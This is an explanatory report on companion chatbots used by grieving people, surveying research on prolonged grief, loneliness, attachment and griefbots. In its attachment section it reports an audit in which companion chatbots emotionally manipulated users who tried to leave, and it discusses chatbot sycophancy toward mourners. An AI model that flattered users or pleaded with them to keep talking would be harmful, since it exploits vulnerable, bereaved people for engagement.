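# Duty of care toward grieving users of companion chatbots

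## Bereavement, companion chatbots and who uses them in grief

A companion chatbot is a conversational AI product that people use as a friend, partner or confidant. Some users talk to it about a death they are grieving, and a few ask it to speak as the person who died. Duty of care toward these users concerns whether the company behind the chatbot must take reasonable steps to protect them from foreseeable harm, and whether a death in a user's life should change how the chatbot responds. Psychologists have studied bereaved people for decades, and other researchers have studied chatbot users for some years. Very few have studied bereaved people who use chatbots, so much of the argument relies on inferences from research on bereaved people and chatbot users separately.

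### Grief and prolonged grief disorder

Bereavement is having lost someone to death, and grief is the emotional, mental and bodily response to that loss. Early grief tends to come in waves of intense longing, often after a reminder of the dead person. The waves usually become weaker and less frequent as the mourner absorbs the fact of the death and returns to other people and daily tasks. How fast this happens depends on the manner of the death, the closeness of the bond, the support available and the mourner's disposition. According to *Global prevalence of prolonged grief disorder during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), 80 to 90% of bereaved people gradually adapt on their own.

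For a minority of bereaved people, grief stays intense and disabling. The World Health Organization named this condition prolonged grief disorder in ICD-11, the revision of its International Classification of Diseases announced in 2018. The diagnosis requires that someone close, such as a partner, parent or child, has died, and that the mourner persistently longs for the dead person or cannot stop thinking about them. The mourner must also feel intense emotional pain, such as sadness, guilt, anger, denial, numbness or a sense of having lost part of oneself. The grief must significantly impair work, family life or another important area, and must have lasted at least six months and far longer than is expected in the mourner's culture.

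The American Psychiatric Association added prolonged grief disorder to its own diagnostic manual, DSM-5-TR, in 2022. Its criteria differ from those in ICD-11, as *Prolonged grief disorder in ICD-11 and DSM-5-TR* (Eisma, 2023) shows. For adults, DSM-5-TR requires that 12 months have passed since the death and that the person has had at least three of eight listed symptoms nearly every day for the past month. ICD-11 doesn't specify a number of symptoms.

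Under either manual, nobody can be diagnosed with the disorder in the first six months after a death, however badly they are doing. A chatbot provider that reserved special care for people with the diagnosis would leave out everyone newly bereaved.

*The prevalence of prolonged grief disorder* (Nafarieh, Krüger and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 35 studies of how many people meet the ICD-11 definition. Among bereaved adults, the nine estimates based on the full criteria ranged from 1.5% to 15.3%, with a median of 6.9%. The median for bereaved parents was 29%, and a single study of bereaved children and adolescents found a rate of 27.7%. Rates fall with time. In one group of bereaved caregivers, 7.3% had the disorder six months after the death and 1.9% after three years. In another sample, the rate was initially 20.9% under a looser definition and was down to 2.5% after four years.

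These numbers vary partly because deaths differ. Eisma cites a meta-analysis that found pathological grief in 49% of people bereaved by unnatural deaths such as accidents and killings. But much of the variation comes from measurement. ICD-11 sets no threshold for the number or severity of symptoms, so each research team has to choose its own. Nafarieh and colleagues counted 81 scoring rules in the studies they reviewed, and only eight applied the ICD-11 definition unchanged. Most of the others dropped the comparison with cultural norms, often while requiring more symptoms of emotional pain.

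Estimates of how many bereaved people have prolonged grief disorder depend on how often a symptom must occur to count. In *Symptoms and levels of ICD-11 Prolonged Grief Disorder*, Shevlin, Redican and colleagues (2023) questioned 1,771 adults in Britain who had lost someone more than six months earlier. They found that 7.9% probably had the disorder if symptoms experienced "sometimes" counted, but 2.4% did if symptoms had to occur often or always. Estimates from the pandemic are even less certain. Li and colleagues pooled 13 studies of people bereaved during COVID-19 and arrived at 24%, but they rated the certainty of that evidence as very low. A range of 5 to 10% seems a fair working figure for bereaved adults in general, though it is clearly too low for parents who have lost a child.

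Whether grief should ever count as an illness is still disputed. *On the concept, taxonomy, and transculturality of disordered grief* (Gouveia, 2024) reports sceptics' complaint that psychiatry treats love as a pathology and tells bereaved people to recover faster. Eisma's objection is more technical and harder to answer.

Statistical studies have found that severe grief differs from ordinary grief only in degree, so any cutoff for severity or duration in a diagnostic manual is arbitrary. In a national Swedish sample of parents who had lost a child to cancer, about a third probably qualified for a diagnosis. For them, the diagnosis seems to describe a normal response to an exceptional loss.

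Defenders of the diagnosis reply that it is uncommon in the general population, which limits the room for overdiagnosis. They also cite a trial in which therapy aimed at grief worked better than therapy aimed at depression, and note that in many countries insurers and health services pay for treatment only when there is a diagnosis. Eisma concedes that refusing funded care to severely distressed people because their grief is not technically a disorder is difficult to defend.

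Chatbot providers can stay out of most of this debate, because a chatbot can respond with more care without a diagnosis and no insurer requires a diagnostic code from them. The critics' concern about stigma still applies, since a mourner may reasonably resent being treated as a patient by software.

### Three ways of using a chatbot in grief

Some bereaved people take up a companion chatbot as a new relationship. CNBC's *What am I falling in love with* (2025) features Daskalov, whose wife of 30 years, Faye, died in 2017. About six years later he created Leah, a chatbot with a synthetic voice and a picture of a young blonde woman, whom he describes as his life companion. Leah does not imitate Faye. A chatbot used this way provides companionship that the user lost through a death, and the death may or may not come up in conversation.

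Others confide in a general assistant, a chatbot sold for many purposes, such as ChatGPT or Claude. Bridget Todd, who has written an audiobook about AI and intimacy, told 404 Media that her interest grew out of her own use of language models after both her parents died. People who already use an assistant, perhaps to draft an email to the funeral home, can confide in it at any hour without downloading anything new or deciding to have an AI companion. *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (2026), a study of ChatGPT users in general, describes the product as informal support that is always available but is not a peer, a clinician or a hotline.

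A simulation of the deceased, also called a griefbot, deadbot or generative ghost, is a chatbot set up to speak as a particular dead person. Its makers feed it the person's texts, emails, voicemails and photographs, and it produces new conversation in that person's style. *AI ghosts are a 'tool of our age'* (Beauchemin, 2026) describes Rebecca Nolan, who was 14 when her father died and who began training a bot on his recordings 15 years later. She said it sounded exactly like him. It also described a camping trip that had never happened, and when she told it to keep to the recordings, they ended up in something like a fight. Nolan used to hold conversations with her father in her head. She now feels that he has moved out of her and into a computer, and she wishes she had never made the bot. Other people report comfort, including volunteers who talked to simulated relatives in a study at the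 University of Colorado Boulder.

Daskalov and Nolan both turned to a chatbot many years after the deaths they were grieving. Two cases are little evidence of how common this is, but they are a reason not to assume that every grieving user was bereaved recently.

Memory lets a companion chatbot store details from earlier conversations and use them in later ones, so a user need not explain again who died. At least one vendor, AI Angels, advertises "deep persistent memory" to grieving people in *How People Are Using AI Chatbots to Process Grief at 3AM* (2026). A persona is the name, character and manner of speaking that a company or a user gives the chatbot. A user can often write one in a few sentences, so an ordinary companion or assistant can become a rough simulation of a dead husband without any specialist service.

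Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with and flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. A chatbot should not simply agree with a mourner who writes that she killed her mother by not calling the ambulance sooner. Alex Cardinell, who runs the companion app Nomi.AI, told Axios that sycophancy remains the hardest problem in companion AI (*AI companions are filling the human connection gaps*, 2026).

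### How common the practice is

The largest survey on AI use in grief comes from Empathy, a company with a stake in the results because it sells bereavement support and estate planning tools, some of them built on AI. Its *Grief in the Age of AI* draws on a May 2026 poll by the research firm Censuswide of 6,002 adults in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom who had experienced a loss. Nearly a quarter of the respondents who used AI had turned to it while grieving, and 97% of that group reported a positive impact.

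The one-quarter figure is more believable than the 97%. According to Empathy's press release, the 97% counts everyone who named at least one positive impact, so it would include someone who only got help with a single form. The release gives no matching figure for people who named a harm. By its count, only one in three of those who used AI in grief went to it for emotional comfort. A third of a quarter is about one in twelve AI users. The other two-thirds of those who used AI in grief presumably wanted help with paperwork, information or wording.

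A second vendor, the AI assistant company Use.AI, reports in *More people are turning to AI for help with grief* that 37% of 2,184 adults said AI had helped them communicate or process emotions about a loss. But the survey mixes mourners with people writing to mourners, as 29% had used AI to draft a condolence message. A smaller share, 21%, had used it for journal-style writing about grief or trauma, which is closer to confiding.

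Independent surveys have asked about emotional use of chatbots but not about bereavement, so they can only help check whether the vendors' numbers are plausible. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, Pew Research Center, 2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults in February. About half used chatbots, and one in ten used them for emotional support or advice. Roughly one in five chatbot users therefore sought emotional support for any reason, which is reasonably consistent with Empathy's figure of one in twelve for comfort in grief.

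Elon University's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) classifies 27% of US adult internet users as "AI companion users", but its definition is broad. It includes anyone who had used a language model for amusement in the previous six months, and amusement was the most common of the listed social and emotional purposes. Only 32% of the group had used a chatbot to discuss their feelings. That is about 9% of adult internet users, which is close to Pew's figure.

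In Elon's survey, 83% of companion users had used ChatGPT in the past six months and 8% had used Character.AI, a service built around personas. If grieving users make similar choices, most of them are talking to a general assistant, and a duty of care that applied only to companion apps would not cover them.

Age complicates the findings. The table shows Elon's figures alongside those in Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026).

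| Age | Emotional support or advice (Pew, US adults) | Companionship (Pew, US adults) | "AI companion users" (Elon, US adult internet users) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 20% | 7% | 36% |
| 30–49 | 13% | 6% | 38% |
| 50–64 | 4% | 2% | 17% |
| 65 and over | 2% | 1% | 14% |

Widowhood mostly affects older people, and about three-quarters of Americans over 65 never use a chatbot. Some elderly widowers have AI companions, as Daskalov's story suggests, but for now they are unusual. A grieving user is more likely to be under 50. In Empathy's poll, too, the rate of use in grief was highest among Generation Z, at 39%.

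Answers about whether companion chatbots help depend heavily on who is asked and how. Elon asked the same companion users about both good and bad feelings, and 77% said they often or sometimes felt better after talking to AI, while 16% said they often or sometimes felt worse. These results are less favorable than Empathy's but more favorable than the general public's view. In Pew Research Center's *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them* (2026), more Americans thought chatbots hurt people who seek support for loneliness, depression or stress than thought they help, although many were unsure. Users may be too generous to a product they chose, and non-users are judging something they have not tried. None of these figures measures how chatbot use affected anyone's grief.

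People are much less enthusiastic about simulations of the deceased than about the other two uses. Only 23% of Empathy's respondents were comfortable with AI recreating a loved one's voice, while 56% were comfortable with it handling practical tasks. Willful, a Canadian company that sells online estate planning, found that 75% of Canadians polled did not want their partner's memories and personality turned into a chatbot, as CTV News reported in *AI ghosts are a tool of our age*. In Ontario, 6% said they would want to keep chatting with a digital version of a loved one, according to Now Toronto's *Would you talk to an AI version of a loved one*. These polls record what people expect to want, mostly about a partner who is still alive, and some respondents may answer differently after that person dies.

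## Loneliness after a death and what chatbots do to it

Social isolation means having few contacts or seeing people rarely. Loneliness is the painful feeling of having less company, or less close company, than one wants. Either can occur without the other, so a widow whose children visit every day may still be lonely. *Social Isolation, Social Support, and Loneliness Profiles Before and After Spousal Death* (Freak-Poli, Kung and colleagues, 2022) cites Australian data in which the correlation between loneliness and isolation was only 0.09, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

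A chatbot cannot reduce isolation, because talking to it is not contact with another person. It might still make an isolated user feel less lonely. It might also leave a user more isolated by taking up time they would have spent with friends.

### Loneliness and isolation in widowhood

The most detailed figures are for widowed people and may not apply to someone who has lost a parent, a child or a friend. Freak-Poli and colleagues used an annual Australian household survey from 2001 to 2019 to follow 749 people widowed between the ages of 55 and 85, and compared them with about 8,000 people of similar age who stayed married. People counted as lonely if they agreed with the statement "I often feel very lonely", and as isolated if they got together with friends or relatives from outside the household less than once a week.

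After the death, loneliness rose steeply and isolation fell. The table shows the percentage-point change in the shares of widowed people who were lonely and who were isolated, compared with more than two years before the death.

| Time since the death | Lonely, women | Lonely, men | Isolated, women | Isolated, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | +19 | +31 | −17 | −19 |
| Second year | +14 | +37 | −19 | −14 |
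| Third year and later | +10 | +16 | −20 | −16 |

In the first year after a spouse's death, the rate of loneliness roughly doubled for women and tripled for men. Men were loneliest in the second year, when friends may assume that the worst is over. After that, loneliness was still above its level before the death, while it barely changed among people who stayed married. Even so, about a year after the death, around 60% of the widows and half of the widowers did not say they were often very lonely.

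Widowers with higher incomes returned to their earlier level of loneliness after the second year, but poorer widowers did not. Income made almost no difference for women. *Is Loneliness After Widowhood Less Prevalent in Recent Times Than Decades Ago?* (Suanet and van Tilburg, 2020) analysed 21 years of data on 700 widowed people in the Netherlands. Those widowed younger became lonelier at first than those widowed later in life, but they recovered better.

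An American study suggests that loneliness after a death may fade sooner. In *Understanding Loneliness Patterns Among Widowed Older Adults Over Time*, Lee and Russell (2023) found that widowed people were lonelier than others in the first survey after the death, but not significantly so in the next one, about four years later. The study included only 137 widowed people, so it could easily have missed a modest difference.

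The average also combines people whose loneliness changed in opposite directions. Thirty-two of the 137 grew lonelier throughout, while 17 who had been the loneliest before the death became less lonely. Some of those 17 had perhaps spent years nursing a dying spouse, or had been unhappily married. The Australian data seem the better guide, and they suggest that loneliness often stays raised for years.

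### Why more company may not help

People often confide most in their spouse, so a spouse's death can take away their main confidant. The evidence is mixed. Freak-Poli and colleagues found no increase in the share of widowed people who said they had nobody to confide in, but they cite an earlier study of about 200 widowed people in which a spouse's death was associated with losing a confidant. These results may be compatible, because a widow can have a daughter to confide in and still miss the spouse who wanted to hear about her day.

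Mourners may also withdraw because company tires them, or because everyone else seems to be getting on with life. In the Australian figures, the average widowed person saw friends and relatives more often than before the death and was no less likely to belong to a club, but a minority may still withdraw.

Friends may avoid mentioning the dead person for fear of causing pain. A survey that counts visits cannot detect this, because a mourner can have lunch with friends every week and never get to talk about what is on her mind.

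Neither seeing more people nor having more support protected the widowed Australians from loneliness. Freak-Poli and colleagues point to attachment theory, which holds that supportive friends cannot make up for the loss of an attachment figure, the person someone relied on for security. *Home Alone*, a study of how widows spend their time, cites similar findings that widowed people with more support are less lonely, but that support alone doesn't resolve their loneliness.

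If regular visits from friends don't relieve a widower's longing for his wife, there is no obvious reason why a chatbot's conversation would. A chatbot has a better chance of easing the part of loneliness that comes from having nobody to talk to about the death, or nobody awake when the grief is worst.

### Filling a gap or displacing people

One hypothesis is that a companion chatbot gives users company they would otherwise lack, without replacing any of their existing social life. If this is right, users should become less lonely and see other people as much as before, and those with the fewest confidants should benefit most.

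The rival hypothesis, displacement, is that talking to the chatbot uses up time and willingness to talk that would have gone to people, and makes human company, which takes effort and can disappoint, seem less worthwhile. If so, time spent with people should fall as chatbot use rises, and loneliness should grow over months even if each conversation is soothing.

A chatbot can take the place of human company for a grieving person at some times and not at others. A widow who talks to one at 3 a.m. isn't giving up time with anyone, but she is if she stays home to talk to it instead of having Sunday lunch with her sister. The Australian data suggest that newly widowed people could lose more contact this way than most people would, since they typically see friends and family more often than they did before the death.

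### What the experiments found

Experiments can show cause and effect because researchers randomly assign who talks to a chatbot. De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, assigned online workers to spend 15 minutes talking to a chatbot, talking to another person, using YouTube or doing nothing. Average loneliness fell by about seven points on a 100-point scale among those who talked to either a chatbot or a person. It did not change significantly among those who used YouTube, and it rose by five points among those who did nothing. The groups were small, with 54 people talking to a chatbot and 46 to a person. The researchers excluded about half the recruits over a comprehension question, but the results held when they were included.

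In a longer experiment, 314 people completed seven daily sessions with a chatbot that remembered earlier conversations, while a control group of 362 only reported how lonely they were. The chatbot users' loneliness averaged 36.6 points before a session and 30.7 after. Their scores after a session were clearly below the control group's on four of the seven days.

However, the relief does not seem to have lasted until the next day. People began their sessions about as lonely as the control group, whose average was between 33 and 37 on the three days reported in the paper's text. Loneliness gradually fell over the week in both groups, which De Freitas and colleagues attribute to the daily check-ins. The abstract of the version published in the *Journal of Consumer Research* (2026), also titled *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, accurately describes the effect as "momentary reductions".

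Another of their experiments helps explain the relief. Loneliness fell by 8.7 points among people who talked to a caring companion and by 2.1 among those who talked to an assistant told to stay formal and avoid emotional responses. It did not fall among those given a chatbot that handled only grammar, arithmetic and unit conversion. The companion's advantage came largely from making people feel heard. This is the best reason to expect some benefit in grief, because mourners whose friends change the subject don't feel heard. General assistants such as ChatGPT are usually warmer than the one in this experiment, so the 2.1-point figure may understate how much they can reduce loneliness.

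Two longer trials were less encouraging. UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a trial with 296 first-semester students at the University of British Columbia. Every day for two weeks, each student either texted a randomly chosen fellow student, talked to a supportive chatbot or wrote one sentence in a journal. Only those who texted a person became less lonely, by around 9% according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. The chatbot did no better than the journal at reducing loneliness.

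The comparison was not entirely fair. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review of research on AI companions, points out that the paired students had briefly met in person and that the chatbot may not have remembered earlier conversations. New students also have a particular reason to value a fellow student, who may become a friend. But these differences don't explain why two weeks of supportive conversation with the chatbot helped no more than writing a sentence a day in a journal.

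The other trial, *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), assigned people either to talk to the companion app Replika or to play games. After 21 days, it found no overall effect on loneliness among the 183 participants.

The timing of the measurements helps reconcile these results. De Freitas and colleagues measured loneliness minutes after a conversation, while the student trial measured it after two weeks. A chatbot can make someone feel better for an evening without making them less lonely by the end of the month. Even brief relief has some value for a mourner, but the longer trials give little evidence that chatbots provide lasting relief from loneliness, and they were too short to show whether chatbots replace contact with other people over a year.

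### Why lonely users are hard to interpret

Surveys of existing users cover longer periods, but they cannot easily separate harm done by chatbots from lonely people's tendency to choose them. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) describes a study of 1,131 users of Character.AI, of whom 244 donated their chat transcripts. Fewer than 12% gave companionship as their main reason for using it, but about half described their chatbots with words such as "friend" or "companion". More than 80% of the donated chats centered on emotional and social support.

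Heavy chatbot use was associated with lower well-being among people who had few friends or relatives they could talk to about personal matters. The link was strongest among those who used the chatbot mainly for companionship. Other heavy users, who were proud of their use or found it meaningful, had good well-being scores.

The first group, people with few confidants who want company, worryingly resembles people who have just lost a main confidant. But they would probably have low well-being even if chatbots did not exist. The survey is equally consistent with Character.AI making them unhappier and with unhappy people going to it for comfort and getting a little. The finding does count against a strong version of the gap hypothesis, in which those with the fewest confidants end up as well off as everyone else.

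Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes (2025), in *CHATBOT COMPANIONSHIP*, surveyed 404 regular users of companion chatbots and found a very weak correlation (0.10) between longer sessions and loneliness. To try to remove the effect of who chooses chatbots, they adjusted for personality, social network size and problematic use, such as losing control over time spent with the chatbot. The correlation was then no longer statistically significant.

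This is less reassuring than it seems, because adjusting for the size of a user's circle of friends would hide the harm if long sessions gradually shrink that circle. The survey questioned people only once, so it could not show whether the long sessions or the small circle came first.

Liu and colleagues also sorted users into seven profiles. Among those with high problematic use, one group (18% of the sample) was less lonely than average and said the chatbot helped their relationships with people, while another (14%) was very lonely and saw few people. The profiles overlap a good deal, so they are at best a rough description of the sample, but they make it unlikely that a limit on hours would separate users who are being harmed from those who are fine.

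### Following users over a year

Researchers can get closer to cause and effect by surveying the same people more than once. For *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the most direct test of displacement so far, the Stanford group surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about 12 months later. People who used the chatbot more intensively at the second survey spent less time with others in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being.

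The differences were small. Someone whose use was one standard deviation (a measure of how widely people differ) above average spent 0.17 standard deviations less time with people, which was associated with a drop in well-being of only about 0.02 standard deviations.

Zhang and colleagues asked about time spent with people in person only in the second survey, so they cannot show that it fell. The results are consistent with displacement, but they would look much the same if people who were already solitary kept using the app. The study also lost 63% of its participants, many of whom had left the recruitment platform. Those who had used chatbots most intensively were less likely to return, and a statistical correction can only partly make up for that.

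For *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn surveyed 2,149 adults in four countries up to four times over a year, according to Hedrih (2026) in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*. People who felt more emotionally isolated used chatbots more for social purposes four months later, and people who increased that use felt more isolated four months after that, so isolation and chatbot use could reinforce each other.

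But the evidence that chatbots make people lonelier depends on a single survey question. When Folk and Dunn used a broader measure of social connection, feeling disconnected still predicted more chatbot use, but chatbot use no longer predicted feeling more disconnected. The evidence that lonely people seek out chatbots is therefore firmer. Folk and Dunn also asked about major events such as moving house, breaking up and becoming a parent, and found that these did not lead to more chatbot use. Hedrih's list of the events does not include a death.

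### The Reddit study and the problem of timing

*Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a study led by Aalto University in Finland, comes closest to addressing grief. The researchers collected Reddit posts by people who wrote about "my Replika", covering the year before and the year after their first post in a Replika forum. They matched 1,984 of these users with people who had posted similarly in the earlier year. One comparison group discussed chatbots such as ChatGPT, another discussed voice assistants, and a third did not post about AI.

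Language about loneliness and suicide increased more among Replika users than in any comparison group. The share of posts that software classified as lonely rose by 0.4 to 0.6 percentage points more, and the share it classified as suicidal by 0.6 to 1.4 points more.

The result for grief is weaker than the study's abstract suggests. Yuan and colleagues scored how pleasant and how intense the grief-related words in a post were, not how often people wrote about a death. These scores rose relative to the two groups interested in technology, but not significantly relative to people who did not post about AI.

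Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* calls the work "one of the first causal, long-term examinations" of the subject. According to the paper itself, however, the study cannot establish true causality, partly because something else may have happened in users' lives at the same time.

Any study that compares grieving users' lives before and after they took up a chatbot would have trouble separating the chatbot's effects from those of the death, because the death is often why they took it up. Suppose a man's wife dies in March and he starts using Replika in April. For most of the year before, his posts are about football and car repairs. For the year after, many of them are about being alone. Matching him with another football fan whose wife is alive will make Replika look harmful even if it helped him.

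Yuan and colleagues also interviewed 18 users of companion chatbots, whose accounts support both hypotheses. A widowed man whose conversations with a friend kept fizzling out practised what to say by talking to a fictional character who resembled her. Another participant, who had lost a partner, confided everything in a celebrity persona with a similar outlook. Another man's chatbot urged him to look for more people when he had nobody around him. But a woman under 25 said that Replika was enough for her and that she no longer saw the need for friends. She had tried to put human connection first, but kept ending up in bed talking to the app. These interviews show that both effects occur, but not how often.

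### How far this applies to bereaved users

None of these chatbot studies recruited people because they were bereaved, and their participants were much younger than most widowed people. The average age was about 40 in the week-long experiment by De Freitas and colleagues and 29 among the Character.AI users who completed the follow-up, while the widowed Australians were about 72 when their spouse died. There is much more research on widowhood itself. *The Long-Term Loneliness of Widowhood* (Vedder, Stokes and colleagues, 2022) included 38 studies in a review of loneliness and marital status.

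The evidence best supports expecting short-term relief for a grieving user, which several experiments found and which depends on feeling heard. Lasting relief is doubtful because neither of the longer trials found any, and even human company does little for the loneliness of widowhood. The risk that chatbot use displaces human contact over months is plausible enough for a provider to guard against, but the measured effects are small and could have other causes.

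A trial with bereaved people could settle much of this. Yuan and colleagues consider random assignment to a companion chatbot impractical and unethical, but the student and Replika trials randomly assigned volunteers. Researchers could recruit bereaved people who already want to try a chatbot and ask a randomly chosen half to wait three months. They would need to count participants' visits and calls from the start, and measure loneliness at times when participants had not just finished a conversation with the chatbot.

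## Attachment to a chatbot after losing a person

Attachment theory helps explain why friends' company does little to ease a widower's longing for his spouse. It is also useful for thinking about what happens when a mourner turns to a chatbot for comfort that a person used to give.

### How attachment shapes grief

The British psychiatrist John Bowlby developed attachment theory to explain why infants cling to the people who look after them. Psychologists later extended it to adults, whose main attachment figure is often a partner. In *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, De Freitas lists four marks of attachment: people try to stay close to their attachment figure, long separation distresses them, they go to that person for comfort when they are upset, and knowing the person is there gives them the confidence to do other things.

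Bowlby understood grief as separation distress that no reunion can end. A child separated from her mother in a shop cries and looks for her, which usually brings the mother back. A man whose wife has died reacts similarly, even though he knows she is dead. He longs for her, listens for her key in the door and keeps going back to places they used to visit. Bowlby called this searching. Each time it fails, the man accepts her death a little more fully. Over months or years, he usually stops expecting her, takes over the things she used to do and finds some comfort in remembering her, which Bowlby called reorganisation.

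If a chatbot speaks as the dead wife, the search finds something. That might comfort the man, delay his adjustment, or do both.

People differ in how secure they feel in close relationships. Anxiously attached people fear that others will leave them and want frequent reassurance, while avoidantly attached people keep others at a distance. Studies of bereaved adults have generally linked anxious attachment to more severe symptoms of prolonged grief. The link with avoidance is weaker and less consistent.

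Most of these studies questioned people only after the death. Losing a husband could itself make a woman more afraid that others will leave her, so the link doesn't prove that insecure attachment causes prolonged grief. Even so, anxiously attached mourners are at higher risk, and they may find it hardest to stop using a chatbot that answers at any hour and gives reassurance whenever they ask. This last point is an inference from attachment theory, not a finding about bereaved chatbot users.

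In 1996 the researchers Dennis Klass, Phyllis Silverman and Steven Nickman argued that a continuing bond, a mourner's lasting inner relationship with the person who died, is a normal part of grief. They were challenging a view, held by many clinicians for much of the twentieth century, that mourners had to detach from the dead to recover. Mourners can keep such a bond without believing that the dead can hear them. A widow may ask herself what her husband would have said, or tell him her news at his grave. Some grief therapists encourage the bond by having clients write letters to the dead person or imagine a conversation.

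The dual process model, developed by the psychologists Margaret Stroebe and Henk Schut, describes healthy grieving as moving back and forth between facing the loss and attending to a changed life. Mourners might face the loss by crying, looking at photographs or going over what happened, and attend to their changed lives by learning to cook for one or meeting new people. By this account, a widower who talks to a simulation of his wife on Sunday evenings and gets on with his life during the week may be grieving well. If he consults the simulation about every decision, he may have stopped moving between the two.

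### What counts as an attachment shift

"Attachment shift" is not an established term in psychology, and a loose definition would include anyone who uses a chatbot a lot. A stricter definition requires that, since the death, the bereaved person regularly turns to a chatbot when upset, for comfort or security that the dead person used to give. It also requires that losing the chatbot permanently would distress them, not just inconvenience them.

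How a person's chatbot use has changed since the death matters. *The "Conversation" about Loss* (Xygkou, Siriaraya and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with ten mourners who used chatbots. Two of them had been using Replika before the death, so their use of it afterwards was not in itself a change.

A user's attachment can shift in two ways. The user may form a new bond with the chatbot as a companion in its own right, as Daskalov seems to have done with Leah, or continue a bond with the dead person through the chatbot. In the second case, the attachment is still to the dead person and only the means of reaching them is new. Habitual use involves neither, though someone who chats with an assistant every evening out of boredom may spend more time on it than a widow who talks to her simulated husband twice a month.

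| Sign | Habitual use | New bond with the chatbot | Bond with the dead person continued through the chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the user opens it | At routine times or for tasks | When upset or with news to share | When missing the person, or to ask what they would have said |
| How the user addresses it | As a tool | By its own name | As "Dad" or "Grandma" |
| What the user does when it gets something wrong | Rephrases the request | Feels hurt or forgotten | Corrects it toward how the person really spoke |
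| What the user does if it disappears | Switches to another product | Misses that companion and wants it back | Grieves for the person again, or tries to rebuild the simulation elsewhere |

These signs come from theory and interviews, so a provider should treat them as reasons to pay attention, not as a test. One of them appears almost word for word in *Remember You* (Li and Lan, 2026), an interview study of people in China who used simulations. When a simulation of her father sounded wrong, one daughter told it, "Dad, you never used to talk to me this way."

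It can be hard to tell whether a user has formed a new bond with a chatbot or is using it to replace the person who died. One widower in the study by Xygkou and colleagues had made Replika his romantic partner, but he described it as more like a replacement for his wife. The bond can also change over time. Sixth Tone's *China's Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* (2026) describes a woman named Chen who modelled a chatbot on an ex-boyfriend. The chatbot was more attentive than he had been, and she began to value it more than her memories of him. Chen was grieving a breakup rather than a death, but a widow could likewise come to value an improved version of her husband more than her memories of him.

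A user can undergo an attachment shift without yet being emotionally dependent on the chatbot. Emotional dependence means relying on the chatbot so heavily that its absence causes distress or that it displaces other support. For example, a widower might be sad to lose a companion chatbot for good but still go on holiday for a week without thinking about it.

### Are companions unusually strong attachment targets?

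De Freitas argues that companion chatbots are "hyper attachment objects" because they combine qualities usually found separately. An heirloom is always there but can't respond. A celebrity has an inner life but doesn't know the fan. A friend responds and cares, but may be asleep, busy or critical. A companion chatbot responds at any hour, seems to empathise and rarely judges, so he expects people to attach to it unusually strongly.

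His best evidence comes from surveys of Replika users, who rated their companion as closer to them than anyone except a close family member. They expected to mourn its loss more than the loss of any other technology, and said only the loss of a beloved pet would grieve them more.

These results are strong, but they come from people who kept using Replika, presumably because they liked it. Such committed users may become much more attached than a typical mourner who tries the app for a fortnight. The mourning question was also about an imagined loss, and the comparisons were with cars, brands, game characters and pets, not people, so the answers can't show that losing a chatbot hurts as much as losing a friend.

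Some of the other evidence is weak. In one interview study of 14 Replika users, some kept the app open at work or made it part of their lunch break. De Freitas counts this as a sign of attachment, but many people use email the same way. He concedes that the evidence is weakest for the claim that companions give users the confidence to do other things.

ChatGPT users ranked the assistant below all their human relationships. Most grieving users are probably talking to a general assistant, so the "hyper" label may not fit what most of them do. But a product's name doesn't reliably show how people use it. Many of the people Li and Lan interviewed had built their simulations in Doubao, a general assistant from the Chinese company ByteDance, and giving an assistant a persona can make it much easier to become attached to.

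There is good evidence that companion chatbots attract stronger attachment than other technologies among the users they suit, but not that they rival people. A bereaved person's attachment to a partner usually grew over years, so kind friends can't replace it, and a new companion chatbot faces the same obstacle. A simulation of the deceased may have less difficulty, because the user is already attached to the person it imitates.

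De Freitas also argues that people are motivated to look after others, and that a companion that seems lonely or hurt can draw on that motive. An audit of five major companion platforms found emotional manipulation on all of them when users tried to leave. One chatbot replied to a departing user, "I exist solely for you, remember?" In an experiment with members of the general public, such tactics kept people talking longer.

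De Freitas suggests that older people who have lost family or pets may be particularly vulnerable because they have fewer others to care for. This is untested, but plausible for a woman who nursed her husband for years. If a simulation of him pleaded with her to stay, she would have to resist her attachment to her husband as well as a design trick.

### What users of simulations report

Research on simulations of the deceased consists mostly of interviews with small groups. *Designing Conversations with the Dead* (Manning, Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) is the study closest to an experiment. Its 16 participants, aged 22 to 50, had lost a relative or friend and were willing to talk to a simulation. Each participant described the dead person's character and way of speaking. During a video call, they then exchanged typed messages with two bots for about 20 minutes each, in random order. One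 bot spoke as the dead person, while the other talked about them in the third person, like a family archivist.

A researcher copied each of the volunteer's messages into ChatGPT, which was running GPT-4, then checked the reply, lightly edited it where necessary and pasted it into the chat. Replies took 60 to 90 seconds. The volunteers knew that a researcher was involved.

Most users preferred the first-person bot. One woman said it was giving her "the closure I needed so bad". Another thanked her grandmother for keeping a childhood promise to visit her after death, and asked her to come again. A few wanted more distance, including a woman who found the first-person bot "almost too real".

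Getting the person's manner right mattered more to volunteers than getting the facts right. They let vague or mistaken details pass, but one man could not get back into the conversation after his simulated stepfather greeted him with the wrong sort of word ("champ", according to CU Boulder).

Several volunteers began calling the third-person bot "grandma" or "grandpa" as soon as it had introduced itself as speaking about their grandparent. A provider that has its bot say "she" instead of "I" to keep mourners from becoming too attached should expect many of them to ignore the difference.

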